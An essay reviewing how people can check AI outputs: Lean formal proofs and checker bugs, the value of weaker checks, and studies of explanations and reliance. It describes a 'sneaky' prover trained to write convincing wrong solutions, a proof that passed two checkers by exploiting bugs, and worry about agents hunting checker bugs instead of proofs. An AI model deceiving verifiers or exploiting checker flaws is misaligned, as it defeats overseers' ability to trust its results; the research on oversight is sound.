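Mathematicians still want to know why a theorem is true. In October OpenAI published hundreds of results, including a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without help from AI. The Lean certificate is enough for someone who wants to use the theorem, but it gives very little insight into why the theorem is true or which idea might solve the next problem.

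### What one still has to trust

A formal proof establishes the intended theorem only if the formal statement matches it. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would be noticed because Lean would reject any attempted proof, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove might go unnoticed.

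Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have thought so. Checking that the code states the right theorem can also be hard. For the classification of finite simple groups, which another company formalised in October, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines. The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check, because experts had already vetted its statement in Lean's main library and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

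The formal proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for a result OpenAI announced about the equations of fluid flow. It also proves that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. A theorem still holds if its formal statement is right and its formal proof passes the check, but someone who reads the paper to learn why it holds may be reading an argument that no machine has checked.

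One must also trust the proof checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that, from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing an odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1 always leads to 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The latest version of nanoda at the time no longer had its bug, and the Lean team had a fix for the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

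Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is pessimistic about independent checkers because its author knows of no case in which one has caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura replies that a second checker still helps, because a false proof then needs two bugs instead of one to be accepted. That is right as long as the two programs don't have the same bug, but another checker, adapted from Lean's own code, did share the kernel's bug.

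Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Its proof shows that the checker never accepts a contradiction, provided a certain form of set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so the reasoning is somewhat circular, and the compiler that builds con-leche could also have bugs. Still, a false theorem would now pass only if there were a flaw in the kernel and another in con-leche, which has been proved free of such flaws.

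Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, that nanoda and con-leche also accepted the exported proof, and that the main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms. Some people worry that AI agents might secretly look for bugs instead of proofs. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an agent do this unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

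Using a checker therefore still requires trust, but that trust is much easier to justify than trust in a model. The checker is public and fairly small, it does the same job for every theorem, and anyone with a large enough computer can run it again.

### What a weaker check is worth

Most rationales are not proofs, and a wrong prediction can come with one that looks fine. How much a successful check should raise a person's confidence depends on how often this happens. By Bayes' theorem,

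P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) / P(pass)
P(wrong | pass) = P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong) / P(pass)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(pass):

odds after the check = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 predictions right, and the rationales for 95% of those, or 760, pass a check. If the rationales for 90% of the wrong predictions, or 180, also pass, then a prediction whose rationale passes is right about 81% of the time. If only 10% of the wrong ones, or 20, pass, that figure rises to about 97%.

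A defence from a fluent writer who can defend either answer is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is right, however good it sounds. A failed check on such a writer's defence is also weak evidence, lowering the doctor's confidence only from 80% to 67%, whereas failing the better check lowers it to 18%.

The most important property of a check is that wrong answers seldom pass it. If half the right answers pass and only 1% of the wrong ones do, a pass raises confidence in an answer from 80% to 99.5%. Formal proof is an extreme case. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, though many true statements have no known proof.

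The pass rates can also change when a model gets several attempts. Suppose it writes ten rationales for its answer and shows the user one that passes. If each rationale for a wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of the ten will pass 65% of the time. A pass then raises confidence to about 86% instead of 97%. Training a model to write convincing rationales can have the same effect, because the training is in effect a long search for rationales that pass.

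### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check, without making its mistakes more convincing. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes their experiments, which used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In some runs the prover had a "helpful" role and earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In others it had a "sneaky" role and earned rewards for convincing but incorrect solutions. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest misleading solutions.

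The researchers aimed for two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Both properties together would make the pass rate in the odds calculation 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. Neural networks reach neither figure, so the researchers settled for approximations and tested soundness against a few kinds of attack.

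For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. With the prover-verifier method, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well at the end of training as at the start, even though the prover had become considerably more accurate. This is encouraging because the training used only a small model as the judge.

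However, the new prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, at 60% against 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method thus produces both a model that is easy to check and one that is good at misleading people.

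Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by first training a solver only to get the right answer, then training a separate translator to turn its solution into one that a verifier can check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right on 57.0%, the translated solutions on 56.9%, and a prover trained in roughly the older way on 22.3%. They caution that the older method may have done badly partly because that prover could not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

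Kim and Lee call the translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it doesn't describe what caused that answer. This standard is acceptable if the user can check the solution. But the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator almost always kept its answer, so the user depends on a verifier that rejects arguments for wrong answers.

### Sources, findings and forecasts

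Outside mathematics, a person can often check part of a rationale. If a model cites a source, the user can look up whether it exists and contains the claim. When the question is what a law, a contract or a patient's record says, this check is nearly enough to confirm the answer. For most other questions, it shows only that somebody made the claim. A model that can search millions of articles will often find a real one to support either answer, and citations for wrong answers will then pass the check almost as often as citations for right ones. The check is more useful if the user also searches for sources that disagree.

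Medical rationales combine facts that a doctor can check with an inference that she usually can't. She can confirm a patient's age and blood pressure in a minute, and a colleague can take another look at a scan. But a rationale that cites only age and blood pressure would pass this check even if it left out the patient's asthma. She could require every rationale to address a fixed list of dangers, including asthma and chronic lung disease. That would expose only the omissions that somebody has foreseen. Some diagnoses have a nearly decisive test, such as a biopsy for many cancers, but the test may be risky, and doctors often use a model to decide whether a patient needs it.

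Some predictions can hardly be checked in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot justify verbally. A model that identifies a rare disease from a patient's face might likewise be right without having any reason a doctor could assess.

Forecasts are harder to check because the outcome comes after the decision. If a model gives a borrower a 30% chance of default, a loan officer can check the income, the debts and the arithmetic, but not the 30% itself. Even the outcome will not settle it, since a borrower with a 30% risk may repay or default. Testing the figure requires the outcomes of many borrowers given the same forecast, to see whether about 30% of them defaulted.

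One also needs a record to know how much a weaker check is worth. The 10% and 90% in the odds calculation are rates at which wrong answers pass, and one can find them only by trying the check on cases with known answers. A model that is right 80% of the time must answer about 1,000 such cases to produce 200 wrong answers. The users in that trial also need to check as carefully as they would in practice, and experiments are needed to show whether they do. With a proof or an odd cycle, logic guarantees that no wrong answer passes a correct check. Relying on any other kind of rationale also means relying on a tested record, though it may be the check's record rather than the model's.

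## Whether rationales help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

A rationale that sounds good may persuade a doctor to skip a check that would have protected her. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on how people use a computer's advice when it comes with reasons. Many measured whether people accepted the advice or liked the system, which does not show whether they relied on it at the right times.

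### Following right advice and overruling wrong advice

Reliance on a model is *appropriate* if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Studies need to measure how often people do each, because overall acceptance and accuracy can both rise while people catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who sees only its predictions follows 85% of the right ones and overrules 50% of the wrong ones, replacing those with the correct answer. She gets 68 + 10 = 78 cases right. With explanations, she follows 95% of the right predictions but overrules only 20% of the wrong ones, and gets 76 + 4 = 80 right. She is more accurate overall, but she now catches 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10, and she does no better than the model alone.

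People's satisfaction with a rationale is an even poorer guide to whether it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, found that people reported more understanding and trust when rationales quoted the source text and reasoned in depth. That part of the study used only correct answers, so it did not test whether these rationales help people catch mistakes.

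Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that under the usual definition, whether reliance is appropriate depends on luck. Suppose two loan applicants are identical on paper, a model predicts that both will repay, and one of them defaults. By that definition, relying on the model was appropriate only for the applicant who repaid, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when one can expect the model to do better than the person. The rates at which people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones are still informative over many cases, but nobody can reach 100% on both when outcomes are partly random.

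### Auditors and amateur investors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that could give a trace of its steps, a justification of those steps, or an account of its overall strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. The study measured persuasion, by looking at how far the auditors moved towards the system's conclusions. Ye and Johnson expect the same result in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields, a persuasive justification of a wrong conclusion is also hardest to catch.

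Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, measured decisions instead. Their model, a logistic regression, predicted whether the shares of 487 large American companies would rise or fall over ten business days. People with no special investing experience decided whether to buy based on each prediction. They saw the prediction alone, or with a chart of the main factors, a short text, or both. The text described the factors in financial terms and mentioned missing evidence that one would expect for such a prediction.

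Across 1,948 decisions, the 33 participants were right 23.9% of the time with the prediction alone, 28.7% with the chart, 29.1% with the text and 32.2% with both. Agreement with the model fell from 85% to 81%, so the improvement did not come from people simply agreeing with the model more often.

These accuracies are low for a choice between two options. The published figures imply that about 79% of the shares rose, while participants bought only 22% of them with the prediction alone and 31% with both justifications. Part of the gain therefore came from buying more in a rising market. The justifications improved participants' decisions, but even with both, only 68% of the shares they bought went up, compared with about 79% expected from picking at random.

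### Explanations against a confidence score

Many later studies tested models that were much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people defer to such a model improved their results, although the model alone would have done better. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose questions on which people and the model did about equally well. They wanted to see *complementary performance*, where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone.

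The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by an expert. For the LSAT, it was a short argument written by an expert. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned bonuses for accuracy.

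On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the model's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any task. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. But for book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

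Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Someone who suspects that advice is wrong still has to find the right answer. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw such explanations written by an expert found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the first group was no more accurate.

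### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

Fok and Weld explain such results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a model outputs only that a route to the exit exists, the user has to solve the maze to check this. If the model also draws the route, the user can check by following it. The route is like the certificates that some algorithms return with their answers, but it can confirm the model's answer and not refute it, because a drawn route that runs into a wall does not show that no other route exists.

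Even a poor model can be useful if people can tell when it is right. Suppose a model labels only 10% of images correctly, but people can always tell from its explanations whether a label is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the model's correct labels and label the rest unaided, and will then be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

Most explanations in the literature highlight words or rank factors to show what influenced the model. Users usually cannot tell from this whether the answer is correct. Such explanations can sometimes expose a flaw, as the asthma rule did, but Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions, because the reasons behind a model's mistakes often look sound. Even when an explanation reveals a bad reason, the answer may still be right, so the user has to work on the problem from scratch. They conclude that, for a single decision, an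 explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the user verify the answer.

Their evidence is a table of 29 experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the model's prediction, for instance by quoting the passage that answers a factual question, and people working with the model did better than either alone in all five. In the other 24 experiments, the combination did better than either alone only three times, and in those three, recommendations and confidence scores had the same effect without explanations.

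The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they could read the studies' results when they did so. They also set a high bar for success, counting Biran and McKeown's experiment as a failure in the table even though justifications made people more accurate than the bare prediction did. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital has reason to want her to decide better, even when the model alone would do better than she does.

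*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that people accept a model's output unchecked when checking would take more time and attention than they have. If so, an explanation that makes checking possible but slow may do little good.

### Explanations written by language models

Explanations from language models are fluent and often argue for the answer, which could help people check it or simply persuade them to accept it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. With clickable sources, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed that an explanation contradicted itself.

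Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that in earlier work of this kind people opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, so the reputation of the sources may have mattered more than their contents. In their experiment, they put the evidence on the same screen and removed the publishers' names. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build one. They could use the model's verdict or ask for more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third only the verdict and a percentage.

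Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. Those who saw written explanations rated them as more helpful, but only 55% to 57% of them opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of the group without explanations. The explanations thus replaced some checking without making reliance noticeably better or worse. Since everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped.

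Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared bare predictions with several kinds of support. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing part of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the model's prediction, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation, but confidence stayed level after the prediction and rose after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, none of the written explanations, heat maps or probabilities improved significantly on the bare prediction.

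The result was very different for LSAT questions. Eighty people answered ten questions each, and the model was right on six of the ten.

| What people saw | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
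| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both rates, as appropriate reliance requires, and only the people who saw them were more accurate than the predicting model, which was right 60% of the time. They still left more than half of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Each row covers 20 people and 80 wrong predictions. The article reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

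The expert's explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, who had cut them to two sentences at most. ChatGPT-5 wrote the others and may have spelled out more of the argument, which would have helped readers find the step where it went wrong. Fok and Weld had classed the experts' LSAT explanations as ones that don't allow verification, and they could reply that ChatGPT-5's do. But if the only sign that an explanation allows verification is that it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, no experiment could count against their thesis. To test it, researchers would have to measure separately how quickly and accurately people can check an answer with a given explanation.

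### Doctors and cited sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a system that searches medical literature and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer and sources. They also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy on the questions rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA.

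The doctors switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when only CORA was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when only they were right. Both rates depended heavily on whether the doctor thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | Doctor saw support in the sources | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
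| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept her answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors treated apparent support as stronger evidence than it was. In the 219 decisions covered by the table, CORA was right 84% of the time when the doctor saw support and 67% of the time when she saw none. So when a doctor disagreed with CORA and found nothing in its sources, CORA was still more likely to be right than she was, yet she usually kept her answer. The study's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by accepting all its answers.

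The citations may not have caused these differences. Every doctor saw the citations, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think they supported it. A trial that showed the same answers with and without citations would settle this.

The table also shows that the measured harm from wrong advice depends on which decisions a study counts. The doctors gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, which is 2.3% of all decisions but 35% of the 48 in which they had a right answer and then received wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy suffered after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. That figure may be low because the pathologists were good at resisting wrong advice or because they rarely received any.

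*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, published in 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone. These trials tested access to a model, so they cannot separate the effect of its reasons from the effect of its answers.

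Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not undo this loss of accuracy. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were given, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), doctors are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. A hospital might therefore have to provide rationales to get doctors to use an accurate model, even if the rationales don't help them catch its mistakes.

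### Reading too much into an explanation

A faithful explanation can still leave people with false beliefs. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. The right answer for the second was "cannot infer from the explanation". One chart ranked blood glucose, insulin and other factors by their importance to the model. It did not show whether raising a person's insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk, but many people thought they could tell.

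When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, people answered correctly 85% of the time with a map of how two factors affect the prediction and 68% with the ranking. They were right 53% of the time with counterfactuals, which state what change would alter the prediction, and 50% with a display of the model's whole structure. When the explanation left the statement open, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% of their answers were right. So the two explanations that people understood best were also easy to over-read, and people who misread an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. For example, a doctor who learns only that asthma is important to a pneumonia model could easily assume that it raises the predicted risk.

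*Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites other studies in which people formed beliefs about the whole model from an explanation of one prediction. As a possible remedy, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing each explanation with a second one that supplies some of what the first leaves out.

### Showing people the model's internals

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested whether ordinary users benefit from seeing information about a language model's internal activations. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. The researchers had found directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits such as empathy, flattery and toxicity. They measured how far each set of instructions moved the activations in these directions, and showed 42 of the participants the results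 in a coloured diagram before they talked to the chatbot.

Afterwards, people who had seen the diagram trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, they did not revise their instructions more often, and their final chatbots were no different. They still rated the diagram 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. The difference in trust is weak evidence, because it was barely significant, it was one of several comparisons, and the change in trust from before to after did not differ between the groups.

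The experiment also shows that people needed help predicting the chatbot's behavior. Before seeing any diagram, participants guessed how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait, and their guesses differed systematically from the measured values for 11 of 15 traits. They overestimated the chatbot's honesty and underestimated its flattery. Nobody guessed again after seeing the diagram, so it is unknown whether it improved their predictions. The diagram showed the model's likely traits but not the steps by which it produces a reply.

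The closest comparison between seeing a computation and seeing only its result comes from Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model simple enough to read, and either showed or hid its weights. People who saw the weights of a small model could predict its outputs better, but they did not follow it more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Bansal and colleagues report that people with a model's help were off by $232,000 on average, people alone by $331,000, and the model alone by $200,000.

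For neural networks, none of these experiments compares all three kinds of support. Cohen and colleagues measured reliance with bare predictions and with rationales, but not with an account of the computation. Karny and colleagues displayed some of the network's internals, but measured trust and confidence instead of correct decisions. No participant received a tested account of a network's mechanism, like the one for how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and then had to decide which of the network's answers to accept. Such an account might be more useful to people who approve a model than to those who act on single predictions. Fok and Weld limit their thesis to individual decisions for a similar reason, and think explanations may be better suited to finding faults in a model and auditing it.
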